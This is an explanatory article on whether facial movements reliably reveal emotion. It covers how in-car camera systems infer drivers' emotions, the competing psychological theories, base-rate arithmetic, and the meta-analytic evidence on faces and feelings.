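# How reliably facial movements reveal emotion, and what the limits mean for in-car emotion recognition

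## What does a car measure when it claims to read a driver's emotion?

In-car emotion recognition uses sensors inside a vehicle, mainly a camera aimed at the driver's face, to assign an emotion or mood to the driver. Carmakers and their suppliers promote it partly for safety, reasoning that angry or upset people drive worse, and partly for comfort, where the car might choose music, dim the lights or change how its voice assistant talks. Both uses assume that a person's face shows what they feel, an old idea that psychologists have disputed for decades.

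The camera used to read emotion usually already serves a driver monitoring system, which tracks the driver's eyes, head and behaviour, chiefly to catch drowsiness and distraction. According to *What ADAS systems detect inside the cabin and where the gaps are*, by the supplier Blueskeye, most systems in production detect head pose, eye closure, gaze direction and whether the hands are on the wheel. ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* lists eyes that close for too long, repeated yawning and a nodding head as signs of drowsiness. In July, Poultney's *All new cars in the EU now require a camera* (2026) reported that the EU had made driver monitoring compulsory on every new car.

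Drowsiness detection also involves some guesswork, since a yawning driver may not be falling asleep. But a driver whose eyes stay shut for two seconds cannot see the road, whatever the reason, so a car can sound an alarm based on the eyelids alone. A scowl is harmless in itself and matters only as a sign of something else. Some suppliers, such as Seeing Machines on its product page *Automotive*, market their systems for monitoring attention, distraction and drowsiness and make no claim about emotion. Others combine the two functions. Smart Eye, a Swedish company that supplies monitoring software to many carmakers, lists "facial expression analysis" alongside drowsiness and distraction in its brochure *Interior Sensing AI* (2025), as a way to understand the occupants' mood.

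### From a camera frame to an emotion

Suppliers differ in the details, but a typical system works in roughly the following order.

The car starts with an image of the driver's face. Smart Eye recommends a two-megapixel infrared camera running at 30 frames per second, and offers positions such as the rear-view mirror and the centre of the dashboard. Infrared solves a lighting problem that Affectiva, an emotion-recognition company Smart Eye bought in 2021, met early on. Affectiva's 2017 paper, *Driver Emotion Recognition and Real Time Facial Analysis for the Automotive Industry*, described bright sun washing out the driver's face by day and a cabin kept deliberately dark at night. Sunglasses, cap visors, hands and phones also blocked the face, and drivers kept turning their heads.

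The software then searches the image for a face and draws a rectangle round it. Next it marks points, called landmarks, on the corners of the eyes, the line of the brows and the edges of the lips. It uses these to rotate and scale the face to a standard position, so that a tilted head does not register as a lopsided mouth.

The software then has to describe what the face is doing. It usually does this with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. FACS divides facial behaviour into numbered action units, each a visible movement. AU 4 lowers the brows and draws them together. AU 6 raises the cheeks and bunches the skin around the eyes, and AU 12 pulls the corners of the lips up and back, as in a smile. Coders can also grade the strength of each movement. The great merit of a code such as "AU 4, strong" is that it contains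 no reference to a feeling, so two people who disagree about what a face means can still agree that the brows went down.

Some products skip action units and use a neural network that works directly on the pixels. The network learns its own internal features, which may not correspond to any named facial movement.

So far the software has measured the face, and a person with the video could check any movement it names. The next step is to infer a feeling from the movement. In a system built on action units, this step is easy to see because a rule or statistical model classes, for example, lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips as anger. A system that works from pixels learns the inference from its training labels. For its early automotive work, Affectiva filmed 27 drivers and collected 1.16 million frames. Team members first drove while making faces for "the 6 emotions" on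 request, and drivers then drove without instructions. A labelling team in Cairo marked emotions in the footage (the company's example is whether a person is happy or not), with several labellers to each frame. A network trained on these observer labels learns to predict what the labellers would mark, which may differ from what the driver felt.

The output is a score for each emotion. A common method takes the network's raw score for each category, raises the number *e* to that power, and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. Suppose a network has seven categories (six emotions and "neutral") and gives anger a raw score of 2, neutral a 1 and the other five a 0. Anger then comes out at 0.49, neutral at 0.18 and the rest at about 0.07 each. The 0.49 is anger's share of a total divided among the seven categories, not a 49% chance that the driver is angry. The scores add up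 to one even if none of the categories fits the driver, who may be carsick or trying to remember something.

Scores from single frames fluctuate, so the software smooths them over time. One simple method adds a tenth of the latest frame's score to nine tenths of the previous smoothed value. If the anger score rises from 0 to 0.9 and stays there, the smoothed score reaches 0.24 after three frames (a tenth of a second) and 0.71 after fifteen frames (half a second). With a threshold of 0.6, the car would ignore a twitch that lasts a tenth of a second but respond to a scowl that lasts half a second. Smoothing cannot remove a persistent error, so a driver who screws up their face at a low sun for ten seconds may produce a stable reading of anger.

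Finally, the system acts, for example by giving an alert, changing the playlist or using a different tone of voice. Smart Eye's *Sheila* (2025) describes an assistant that feeds data on eye movements, facial expressions, posture and activity to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model uses this data to adjust what it says to the driver.

Finished products show facial movements and feelings side by side, which makes it easy to miss that the feelings are inferred from the movements. Smart Eye's *Welcome to the World of Affectiva's Emotion Sensing AI* (2025) announced a demonstration for the January 2026 CES, the consumer-electronics fair in Las Vegas, with eight readings on one screen: Engagement, Valence, Joy, Disgust, Brow Furrow, Brow Raise, Mouth Open and Downturned Mouth. Anyone can check a recording to see whether a person's brow furrowed, but the recording can't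 settle whether the person felt joy.

### Six categories, or two numbers

Emotion-recognition systems most often cover anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and sometimes others. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces and feelings, concentrated on these six because users of emotion research ask for them most. The review also quotes Microsoft's description of an emotion-detection service of the time, which offered the six plus contempt and neutral. Smart Eye says its full software covers nine emotional states and more than 20 facial expressions.

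The six emotion categories came from psychology laboratories, and nobody chose them with driving in mind. They include disgust, though it is unclear how a car should respond to it, and leave out stress, which probably matters much more to driving.

The alternative is to drop the categories and report two numbers, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Contentment is pleasant with low arousal, excitement is pleasant with high arousal, and boredom is mildly unpleasant with low arousal. This output is more modest, but it may be enough for some purposes. Picking music, for example, perhaps only requires knowing whether the driver is enjoying it. But anger and fear get similar scores because both are unpleasant and highly activated, and a car should presumably respond differently to a furious driver and a frightened one. The system also still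 has to infer a feeling from a movement, as when it raises the valence score because the lip corners went up.

### What three theories predict about faces

Most people, and many products, assume what Barrett and colleagues call the common view, that each basic emotion has its own facial configuration (a set of movements that occur together) from which an observer can identify the emotion. Researchers who study faces hold more complicated positions, three of which matter here. Their defenders debated them in an exchange moderated by the philosopher Andrea Scarantino (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015, in *Debate*).

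Basic emotion theory is the closest to the common view. According to the theory, a few emotions are evolved programmes, each with characteristic signals. In Ekman's version, every member of the anger family shares lowered and drawn-together brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips, so an angry driver should tend to show some variant of that face. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defended the theory in the 2015 debate, hold a much looser version. They think emotions are expressed over time through the voice, gaze, head, posture and touch as well as the face, and that some emotions, such as gratitude, have no distinct facial expression. They still expect distinct facial movements for the original six emotions, but think these vary with the person and the context and correlate only weakly with the feeling. They put the correlations between the expected movements and what people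 say they feel at roughly .25 to .40. Their version gives less support than the theory's early form to a classifier that sorts still images of faces into six emotions.

According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's constructed emotion theory, the brain builds each episode of emotion in its context from bodily sensations and past experience, and "anger" is a name for a large and varied family of such episodes. The theory therefore predicts no standard angry face. The same driver might scowl at one tailgater, laugh at the next and go very still at a third, and be angry all three times. Basic emotion theory treats such differences as variations on a common pattern, whereas in Barrett's theory the category consists of the varied episodes themselves. If her theory is right, a camera with no information about the situation would lack most of what it needs to identify the driver's emotion.

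Alan Fridlund defends the behavioural ecology view, which holds that facial displays serve to influence other people rather than to report feelings. A smile makes friendly contact more likely in some settings, and a scowl may be a demand that someone back off. If so, what people show should depend on who is there to see it and what they want from that person. This prediction is awkward for in-car emotion recognition, because the typical driver is alone. Fridlund also rejects the claim that faces "convey happiness", because he knows of no scientific method for confirming when happiness is present or absent. Keltner and Cordaro agree that signalling intentions is central to expression, but think that the intention and the feeling usually occur together.

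The common view is therefore a stronger claim than any of the three current theories. Barrett and colleagues concluded that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough to diagnose an emotion from a face. One of the five authors originated constructed emotion theory, which is a reason to check the underlying numbers as well as the conclusion. It is not much of a reason to dismiss the conclusion, given what the other side had conceded four years earlier.

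### What is on sale, and what is only on show

The clearest example of an emotion function in a car on sale is in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Mercedes-Benz (2025) says in its launch press material that the car's voice assistant "recognises emotions and can respond accordingly" during a conversation. The assistant appears on the screen as a star that is normally blue. The star turns green when the assistant detects a positive mood, becomes more vivid for marked happiness or excitement, and turns orange or red for either anger or sadness, although these two emotions call for different responses.

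Mercedes-Benz does not name the sensor behind its emotion recognition, and it may well not be a camera. SlashGear's *CES 2024* (2024) reported that the company's chief software officer, Magnus Östberg, told reporters in January 2024 that it could detect mood from the voice, or from the face if the customer had enabled that. After the launch, *New Mercedes-Benz CLA can recognize your emotions and react to them*, from the car site Supercar Blondie, described a system that uses only the sound and tone of the voice. That is a weak source, but it fits the company's own wording, which ties the function to active dialogue. *The new MBUX generation and the MBUX Virtual Assistant* (2026), a Mercedes-Benz factsheet that accompanied the electric C-Class in April, does not list emotion recognition among the features, and it says the avatar takes its colour from the ambience style the driver has selected.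 The company may have dropped the function or only stopped advertising it.

For camera-based systems, the evidence comes from suppliers. On its *Interior Sensing* page, Smart Eye tells carmakers that its software can "measure complex and nuanced emotions and cognitive states", and that a car could adjust temperature, lighting, seats and entertainment in response. *Smart Eye lägger till kupéövervakning i befintligt DMS-program*, a Swedish electronics news report published by Evertiq in October 2026, counts 380 car models from 24 manufacturers for which Smart Eye has won contracts. Nearly all of those contracts are for driver monitoring. Four manufacturers have chosen the wider interior-sensing package, for 19 models. Evertiq describes the cabin part of that package as software that registers who is in the car and what they are doing, and doesn't mention what they feel. A carmaker can buy the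 package and leave the emotion outputs switched off, so the 19 models are little guide to how many cars on the road assign emotions to anyone.

In its announcement for CES, Smart Eye (2026) says that its detection of alcohol impairment is already reaching customers. But the announcement lists Sheila, its "empathetic" assistant, among the demonstrations, and the company's brochure calls Sheila a concept. LG was at a similar stage a year earlier. It claimed that its monitoring system could identify a driver's emotional state from heart rate and facial expression, and presented the system at CES 2025 through interactive simulations (LG, 2024). Smart Eye calls its measures of engagement, valence and attention "validated", and LG says that its technology can "accurately analyze" driver status, but neither company gives an error rate with its claim.

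Companies have made announcements like these for years. In 2017 Affectiva wrote that carmakers were already adding such capabilities to existing cars. In *Our Future Smart Cars Will Be Embodied Digital Assistants* (2021), the Chinese carmaker NIO said that its assistant NOMI would detect a user's mood through the cabin cameras and might greet a tired user with relaxing music and corny jokes. The 2025 brochures offer much the same, with a language model added.

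Carmakers are also still funding early research. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a new dataset for recognising emotion in the cabin in *InCarEmo*, and four of them work for the Chinese carmaker SERES. 杜, 李 and 贾 (2026), in *给汽车装上“情绪雷达” 中国团队打造新一代AI座舱* for the China News Service, report that student researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing sit in a simulated cockpit while instruments record their brain waves, skin conductance and heart-rate variability. Ford has applied for a patent on a car that reads lips when the roof is down and the wind drowns out speech, according to Biometric Update in *Lip reading, emotion sensing, face biometrics vie for place*. The car would also watch for a confused expression and respond by speaking louder or more slowly. Confusion is not one of the six categories, and a wrong guess would do the driver very little harm.

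## What would justify inferring an emotion from a face?

When a car detects a scowl and reports anger, it infers one of the possible causes of the scowl. Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference. It depends on the probability that a person is in a certain emotional state given that their face has moved in a certain way, which they write as p(emotion | configuration). People make the same inference when they take a smile to mean that someone is happy, and they rarely notice that they are guessing.

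Experiments that record faces during an emotion mostly measure the reverse probability, p(configuration | emotion). Researchers try to make people angry and count how many scowl. The two probabilities are easy to confuse and can differ greatly. Nearly every driver with a burst tyre slows down, but very few drivers who slow down have a burst tyre. Likewise, even if every angry driver scowled, most scowling drivers might not be angry.

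### Four criteria

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring an emotion from a face: reliability, specificity, generalisability and validity. They think researchers should call a facial configuration an "emotional expression" only if it strongly meets all four, and should otherwise just call it a scowl or a smile.

Reliability is how often the expected facial configuration appears when the emotion is present. If a driver gets angry forty times in a month and scowls ten of those times, the scowl is 25% reliable for that driver. Reliability alone can mislead, because a driver who scowls through every journey also scowls whenever they are angry. Their scowl is 100% reliable, but the car cannot use it to tell when they are angry.

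Specificity is how rarely the configuration appears when the emotion is absent. A scowl has poor specificity for anger if the driver also scowls at low sun, a confusing junction or the satnav. Under the review's demanding standard, a scowl counts as the expression of anger only if it does not accompany any other state, such as confusion or indigestion, more often than chance would predict.

Generalisability is whether these patterns hold for other people, cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues ask whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, and whether results from rich Western societies hold in small, remote communities. A carmaker might also ask whether results from students watching film clips in a laboratory apply to a tired van driver on a wet motorway.

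Validity is whether the person really is in the emotional state. If participants in a simulator scowled every time another car cut in front of them and at no other time, in every country tested, a scowl would be an excellent sign that a car had just cut in. Researchers would still have to show that the participants were angry, rather than startled or concentrating on braking. Barrett and colleagues found that studies almost never address validity, so their review grades the evidence only on the other three criteria.

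Low reliability and specificity would not settle the argument between constructed and basic emotion theory. Constructed emotion theory predicts both, according to the review's *Supplemental Material*, but basic emotion theorists can attribute a missing scowl to factors other than the emotion itself. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, a study of actors' photographs, lists several such factors, including social rules about what to show, deliberate control of one's feelings and differences in facial muscles. The explanation hardly matters for a car, because the camera can't detect a scowl if an angry driver hides the anger.

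### Why beating chance is not enough

Most studies compare their results with chance, the result expected if facial movements had no connection with emotion. A scowl that appeared no more often in anger than at other times would carry no information about anger, so the common view has to pass this test, but passing it proves very little.

Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers observe 1,000 angry drivers and 1,000 calm ones, and that 25% of the angry drivers scowl, compared with 20% of the calm ones. If anger made no difference to scowling, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a hundred, so the researchers could truthfully report that people scowl in anger more than chance predicts. Yet three quarters of the angry drivers did not scowl, and a fifth of the calm ones did.

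Barrett and colleagues therefore also ask how large the effect is, using bands adapted from a 1999 paper by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. A rate of 70% to 90% counts as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate, 20% to 39% as weak, and anything below 20% as no support. They also treat a correlation of .20 to .39 as weak, although a correlation is not a rate. A correlation of .30 between anger and scowling means that differences in anger account for about 9% of the variation in scowling (.30 squared). On either measure, "weak" means that people sometimes scowl when they are angry but usually don't, and that influences the experiment did not measure, which Barrett and colleagues call context, probably explain much of the difference.

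The bands draw on thresholds from Haidt and Keltner, and Keltner defends basic emotion theory, so critics did not devise them to make the theory fail. The correlations that he and Cordaro gave in 2015 fall almost entirely within the weak band, as do most of the rates that researchers have measured since. The bands are rough, though. Haidt and Keltner were judging how consistently people put the same label on a face, and Barrett and colleagues say only that the thresholds "presumably" also suit studies of how often people make that face. Barrett and colleagues also interpolated the moderate band themselves. More importantly for a car, the bands don't account for how common anger is.

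### What one scowl is worth

Bayes' rule turns the probability that experiments measure into the one a car needs. The probability that a driver is both angry and scowling equals p(angry) × p(scowl | angry). It also equals p(scowl) × p(angry | scowl). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(scowl) gives:

p(angry | scowl) = p(scowl | angry) × p(angry) ÷ p(scowl)

Scowls occur both when the driver is angry and when the driver isn't, so the bottom of the fraction has two parts:

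p(scowl) = p(scowl | angry) × p(angry) + p(scowl | not angry) × p(not angry)

The calculation needs three inputs: how often the driver scowls when angry (the scowl's reliability), how often the driver is angry (the base rate), and how often the driver scowls when not angry (the false-positive rate). To use invented numbers, suppose a driver is angry in 2% of minutes, and scowls in 25% of those minutes and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 minutes, the driver is angry in 200 and scowls in 50 of those. The driver also scowls in 490 of the 9,800 minutes without anger. The driver is therefore angry in only 50 of the 540 scowling minutes, or about 9%.

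The table shows what happens when the scowl becomes a better sign and anger stays at 2%.

| Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Scowling minutes, angry | Scowling minutes, not angry | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 50 | 490 | 9% |
| 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 25% | 1% | 50 | 98 | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 180 | 980 | 16% |

If reliability rose from 25% to 90%, which would be a huge scientific advance, nearly three in four scowls would still be false alarms. Even if the driver scowled in every angry minute, only 29% of scowls would indicate anger. Minutes without anger outnumber angry ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of scowling in those minutes produces more scowls than anger does. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would therefore help more than raising reliability. With reliability still at 25%, a scowl would be as likely as not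 to mean anger only if the driver scowled in about 0.5% of the minutes without anger.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most surprising. A scowl with 90% reliability and 90% specificity is at the top of the strong band on both criteria, yet a car that inferred the emotion from it would still be wrong more than four times out of five.

Reliability does matter for a different error, missing real anger. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, the driver shows no scowl in 150 of the 200 angry minutes. The absence of a scowl is also weak evidence against anger. With the original figures, it lowers the probability of anger only from 2% to 1.6%.

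The probability that a scowl means anger depends on the base rate of anger, even when the face and the camera stay the same. If the same driver is stuck in gridlock and angry in 20% of minutes, a scowl means anger 56% of the time. In a laboratory test where half the recordings show angry people, it means anger 83% of the time. A developer who saw only the laboratory result would greatly overestimate how often a scowl means anger on an ordinary drive.

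The false-positive rate strongly influences the answer, but it is the input researchers know least about. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies of spontaneous faces do not report how often a facial configuration appears when the emotion is absent. Their summary table lists specificity as "unknown" for sighted adults, for both spontaneous and posed faces.

### Who decides that the driver was angry?

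The example also assumes that somebody knows which 200 minutes were angry. In a real study, somebody has to judge that. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no objective measures of the body or brain, alone or combined, reliably tell one emotion category from another. For example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and it also rises in other emotions.

Researchers therefore rely on judgement. Sometimes they assume that a situation produces a certain emotion, for example that an electric shock causes fear rather than irritation or curiosity. Sometimes they ask observers, and often they ask the participants themselves. But all of these are judgements about a hidden state, and the study was supposed to test whether hidden states can be read. So the study measures how well a face agrees with somebody's opinion, though researchers often call this "accuracy".

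The review describes a 1983 study in which Stenberg, Campos and Emde gave babies a cookie, then took it away and put it where the babies could see but not reach it. The babies scowled, and the researchers took this as anger. Years later, Campos's team decided that these facial movements went with distress in general and were not reliable signs of anger. A simulator study would be open to the same objection if it had another car cut in and labeled the next ten seconds "anger".

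The reasoning is even more circular in the collections of face photographs that many researchers use. As *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* explains, a face counts as an expression of anger in these collections if most people label it "anger". There is little evidence on whether such faces predict what the person will do next, which is arguably the most important thing for an in-car system to predict.

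Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, attribute some of this confusion to researchers treating three questions as one: what people's faces do, how accurately observers infer the feeling behind a face, and how observers respond to a face's appearance, whatever the person feels. Agreement among labellers, such as Affectiva's team in Cairo, is evidence only about the third question.

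This limitation is not enough reason to dismiss the studies. Self-report is flawed because people forget, misjudge themselves or struggle to put feelings into words. But a driver's report that they were furious when the van pulled out is usually the best evidence available. Doctors accept the same limitation when they ask patients how much something hurts. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that experts also rely on agreed human judgement to define schizophrenia and depression. They are more worried that emotion researchers have adopted everyday categories such as "anger" unchanged. They suggest that software could search the data for categories without being given labels, but when they wrote, they knew of no emotion study that had done so.

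Faulty self-reports may make the link between faces and feelings look weaker than it is, because random errors pull a correlation towards zero. If only 60% of the variation in people's anger ratings reflected real differences in anger, a measured correlation of .30 would correspond to a true one of about .39 (.30 divided by the square root of .6), which is higher but still in the weak range. However, the errors may not be random. If people rate themselves angrier because they notice that they are scowling, the measured correlation will be too high.

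### A clue, but not a diagnosis

A weak sign can still be informative. In the original example, seeing a scowl raised the probability of anger from 2% to 9%. A second sign, equally informative and independent of the scowl, would raise it to 34%, although movements of the same face are seldom independent. Whether 9% is enough depends on what the car does with it. Switching to calmer music does little harm if the driver was only squinting, but if the car reported drivers to an insurer as angry on the same evidence, about 91% of the reports would be wrong.

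Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019), published by the Child Emotion Lab, the laboratory of one of the five authors. They concluded that a scowl can express anger, but that angry people do many other things with their faces and people scowl for many other reasons. They do not claim that faces are uninformative, and they think facial movements might eventually support a diagnosis if researchers measured them over time and together with the context.

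Many emotion researchers would probably describe the evidence more favourably. In a 2014 survey that the review cites, 119 of the 149 who replied said there was compelling evidence that some emotions have universal facial or vocal signals. But the survey had no question about how much expressions vary. A signal could exist in every culture but occur too rarely, or in too many other states, to show what a particular driver feels.

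In their review, Barrett and colleagues tell technology companies that their products detect facial movements, not emotional expressions, and that attempts to read feelings from the face without context are "at best incomplete, and at worst entirely lack validity", however sophisticated the algorithm. In a note, they exempt some applications, such as detecting drowsy drivers, because these do not try to infer an emotion.

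## How often do people make the expected face when they feel an emotion?

People who feel an emotion usually do not make the face commonly associated with it. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise, and found the full expected set of facial movements in about 13% of cases. Critics concluded from the same results that emotions and facial expressions do occur together reliably. The way researchers get these numbers helps explain the disagreement.

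### Filming a feeling

The psychologist Carney Landis pioneered the standard experiment on this question in 1924. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) divides it into four steps: researchers produce an emotion, check that it occurred (usually by asking the person), measure the person's facial expression, and calculate how closely the feeling and the expression match.

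*Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical experiment with 31 students at Hiroshima University. Each student watched four film clips alone at a computer. The clips were meant to produce surprise, amusement, disgust and sadness, and included 30 seconds of *Pink Flamingos* for disgust and nearly three minutes of *The Champ* for sadness. After each clip, the student rated 16 feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 8 ("the strongest in my life"). The computer's camera filmed the students secretly, because people who know they are being filmed may adjust their faces. Afterwards the researchers told the students about the camera and offered to delete the recordings. One student accepted and a camera fault ruled out another, which left 29 students and 116 recordings. Two people who did not know the hypothesis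 picked the moment when each face reacted most, and coders recorded the action units.

The self-reports were necessary. The researchers had chosen a scene from *When Harry Met Sally* to evoke amusement, but the first ten students reported more embarrassment and confusion, so the team switched to another clip.

Namba and colleagues tested whether the students' ratings predicted each of 20 action units and found a significant link for three: the inner brow raise (AU 1), the tightened eyelids (AU 7) and the raised upper lip (AU 10). With only 116 recordings, they could easily have missed weaker links, so some of the other 17 movements may also be related to feelings.

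Other researchers stage an event instead of showing a film. To surprise participants, Schützwohl and Reisenzein (2012) arranged for them to leave the laboratory and find themselves in a strange new room. Some researchers attach electrodes to the face, a method called electromyography (EMG). It detects muscle activity too faint to see, but it also picks up tension unrelated to emotion, and the electrodes probably keep participants aware that their face is being studied.

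### Why 13% and .30 are different kinds of number

Durán and Fernández-Dols ran three analyses. The first included only studies whose coders had used FACS to look for the full expected configuration. The average co-occurrence was .13, so the whole expected face appeared in roughly 13 of every 100 cases of an emotion. The second also included partial configurations and other coding systems, and the average rose to .23. The third used studies that measured intensity to test whether people who reported a stronger emotion also made a stronger version of the expected face. The average correlation was .30. The link between feeling and face was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. By Barrett and colleagues' criteria, .13 is no support for the common view, and .23 and .30 are weak support.

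The correlation of .30 measures how closely the amount of emotion is related to the amount of facial movement, such as whether more anger goes with more scowling. It does not mean that 30% of people made the face. To get that percentage, researchers would record whether or not a scowl appeared each time a person was angry.

How often people make the full expected face is a separate question from how closely their facial movements correlate with the emotion. Suppose three drivers rate their anger at 2, 4 and 6, and lower their brows by one, two and three millimetres, but never tighten their lips. The correlation between anger and brow-lowering is 1.0, yet a coder who requires tightened lips for the full angry face records it in 0% of cases. If all three drivers instead made the same full scowl, the proportion would be 100%, but there would be no correlation to calculate because the scowls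 don't vary, and no way to tell from the faces who is angriest.

A car that makes a yes-or-no decision about anger depends mostly on the proportion of angry minutes in which the driver scowls. The driver in the earlier example scowled in 25% of angry minutes and 5% of other minutes, and a scowl meant anger 9% of the time. If the driver scowled in only 13% of angry minutes and nothing else changed, a scowl would mean anger 5% of the time. Counting partial scowls would catch more angry minutes, but a partial scowl may be only lowered brows, so false alarms would presumably increase too.

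The averages rest on a fairly large body of work. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) cite almost identical figures (a proportion of .22 and a correlation of .31), probably from an earlier version of the same meta-analysis. They report that it covered 131 effect sizes from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. But Durán and Fernández-Dols also found that results differed between samples, and concluded that facial expressions need a more complex explanation. The 13% figure is an average across varied cases. Some emotions in some situations produce the expected face much more often, and others almost never do.

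### Two meanings of "reliably"

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, rejected the conclusion of Durán and Fernández-Dols's meta-analysis. They estimated that the association between emotions and the predicted facial signals was up to 50% larger than a typical social-psychology finding, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They argued that the true association is larger still, because Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analyses of happiness excluded studies of amusement and studies that compare each person with themselves.

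Whether a study compares people with themselves or with each other can greatly affect its result. Suppose Ana has a still face and Ben a lively one, and both smile more when they are happier. On a scale of smile strength from 0 to 10, Ana smiles at 1 when mildly happy and 3 when delighted, while Ben smiles at 5 and 8. Each person's smile matches their feelings perfectly. But if a researcher films Ana delighted and Ben mildly happy, the less happy person has the bigger smile, and happier people seem to smile less. A study that films each person once and compares them all can't separate differences in feeling from differences in how lively their faces are. This distinction has some relevance to cars too, since a car often has the same driver every day and its system could in principle learn what is normal for that driver's face.

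The complaint that amusement was left out is also reasonable, because Ekman counted it as a form of happiness and it has the strongest known link to facial expression. But including it would raise only the figure for happiness, which would not help a carmaker trying to detect angry drivers.

Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal". They seem to mean something close to reliability as Barrett and colleagues define it, and 13% is low by that measure. Their critics, Witkower, Rule and Tracy, seem to use "reliable" to mean that the association is consistently present and large by the standards of their field, so the two conclusions may be compatible.

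If anger and scowling correlate at .30 across drivers and both follow bell curves, a driver who scowls more than the typical driver has about a 60% chance (½ + arcsin(.30)/π) of also being angrier than the typical driver. Without seeing the face, the best estimate would be 50%. Across thousands of people, that difference is strong evidence for a psychologist who wants to know whether anger affects the face at all. But a car that used scowling to judge whether one driver was angrier than typical would be wrong about 40% of the time.

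The same contrast appears in a much larger dataset from researchers sympathetic to reading emotion from faces, including Dacher Keltner and staff of Hume AI, which builds emotion-reading software. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos. When their model used a single recording to predict the average feeling a video produced, the correlation was only .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. It rose towards .70 and .80 as they averaged the faces of more viewers of the same video.

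Averaging across people helps because the quirks of individual faces cancel out. Cowen and colleagues estimate that one American recording captures 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average face. If one recording captures a share *s*, then *N* recordings capture *N* × *s* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *s*), so ten American viewers would capture about 63% and a hundred about 94%. This could help an advertising agency that tests a commercial on a hundred people, but a car has only one driver. The car can average thousands of frames of that driver, but this removes only what changes from frame to frame, and a driver who tends to keep a straight face will do so in most of them.

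The experiment's figures may be too high for drivers, because the researchers told participants to "use your face expressively" so that others could understand their feelings. They added this instruction after people in pilot tests said they had held back. Another feature of the experiment may have lowered the figures. The model had to predict what the average viewer felt, but people react differently to the same video. In a separate analysis, Cowen and colleagues found that 70% of what faces revealed about reported feelings was particular to the individual, so some faces that didn't match the average may have matched their owners' feelings quite well. The researchers could not measure how well, because they did not know how consistently people had reported their own feelings.

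### Amusement shows, anger mostly doesn't

The results differ widely among the six emotions, which an average hides. Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed the laboratory evidence for each emotion separately. The table gives the percentage of people who showed at least part of the expected face, and the average correlation between feeling and face across each person's own reactions.

| Emotion | People who showed at least part of the expected face | Average correlation within a person |
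|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57–100% | .56 to .73 |
| Other positive emotions | not reported | .04 to .36 |
| Surprise | usually under 40%, at most 53% | .46 |
| Disgust | 11–37% | .04 to .35 |
| Sadness | not reported | .10 to .40, and .74 in one study |
| Anger | 4% | .19 |
| Fear | 6–33% | .06 to .11 |

Amusement is the clear exception. Jokes made 57% of people smile, an unexpected funny event made 90% smile or laugh, and everyone smiled with raised cheeks when an experimenter clowned around. But only 23% of people who heard jokes both smiled and raised their cheeks, the combination that Ekman's theory links with real enjoyment.

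The familiar surprised face has raised brows, wide eyes and a dropped jaw. Across the experiments, only 0% to 7.6% of surprised people showed all three parts. Among people who walked out of the laboratory into the wrong room, each part appeared on between 21% and 33% of faces. The table leaves out one disgust experiment, which reported figures of 67% and 79%, because its coders also counted lowered brows as a sign of disgust.

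Anger probably matters most for road safety, but the evidence on it is some of the thinnest. Hubbard and colleagues (2002) had seven- and eight-year-olds lose a game and a prize to another child who was secretly working for the researchers and cheated. On average, only 4% of the children showed an angry face in response to the cheating, and the correlation between reported anger and angry faces was .06. Lerner and colleagues (2007) had an experimenter harass people during a stressful test, and found higher correlations, of .27 and .35, between anger and angry movements of the lower face. The within-person correlation of .19 comes from a single 1980 study, in which people imagined annoying scenes while electrodes measured their brows. A carmaker could fairly say that nobody has properly tested how often furious adults scowl, but it would be harder to call the results so far encouraging.

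The one high figure for sadness, a correlation of .74 between sad feelings and sad faces (Mauss et al., 2005), also needs some caution. The film clip showed a crying woman, so some viewers may have been copying her expression. The study also used observers' judgements instead of coded facial movements, and the observers may have reacted to a lowered head.

Newer work with automatic measurement fits this pattern. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a webcam to record Korean adults watching joyful, frightening, sad and neutral video clips alone. The commercial software iMotions scored their faces for emotions from 0 to 100, and the participants rated their feelings from 0 to 9. Among the 148 people analyzed, the correlation between ratings and software scores was .43 for joy, .28 for anxiety and .14 for sadness, the last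 too small to distinguish from chance.

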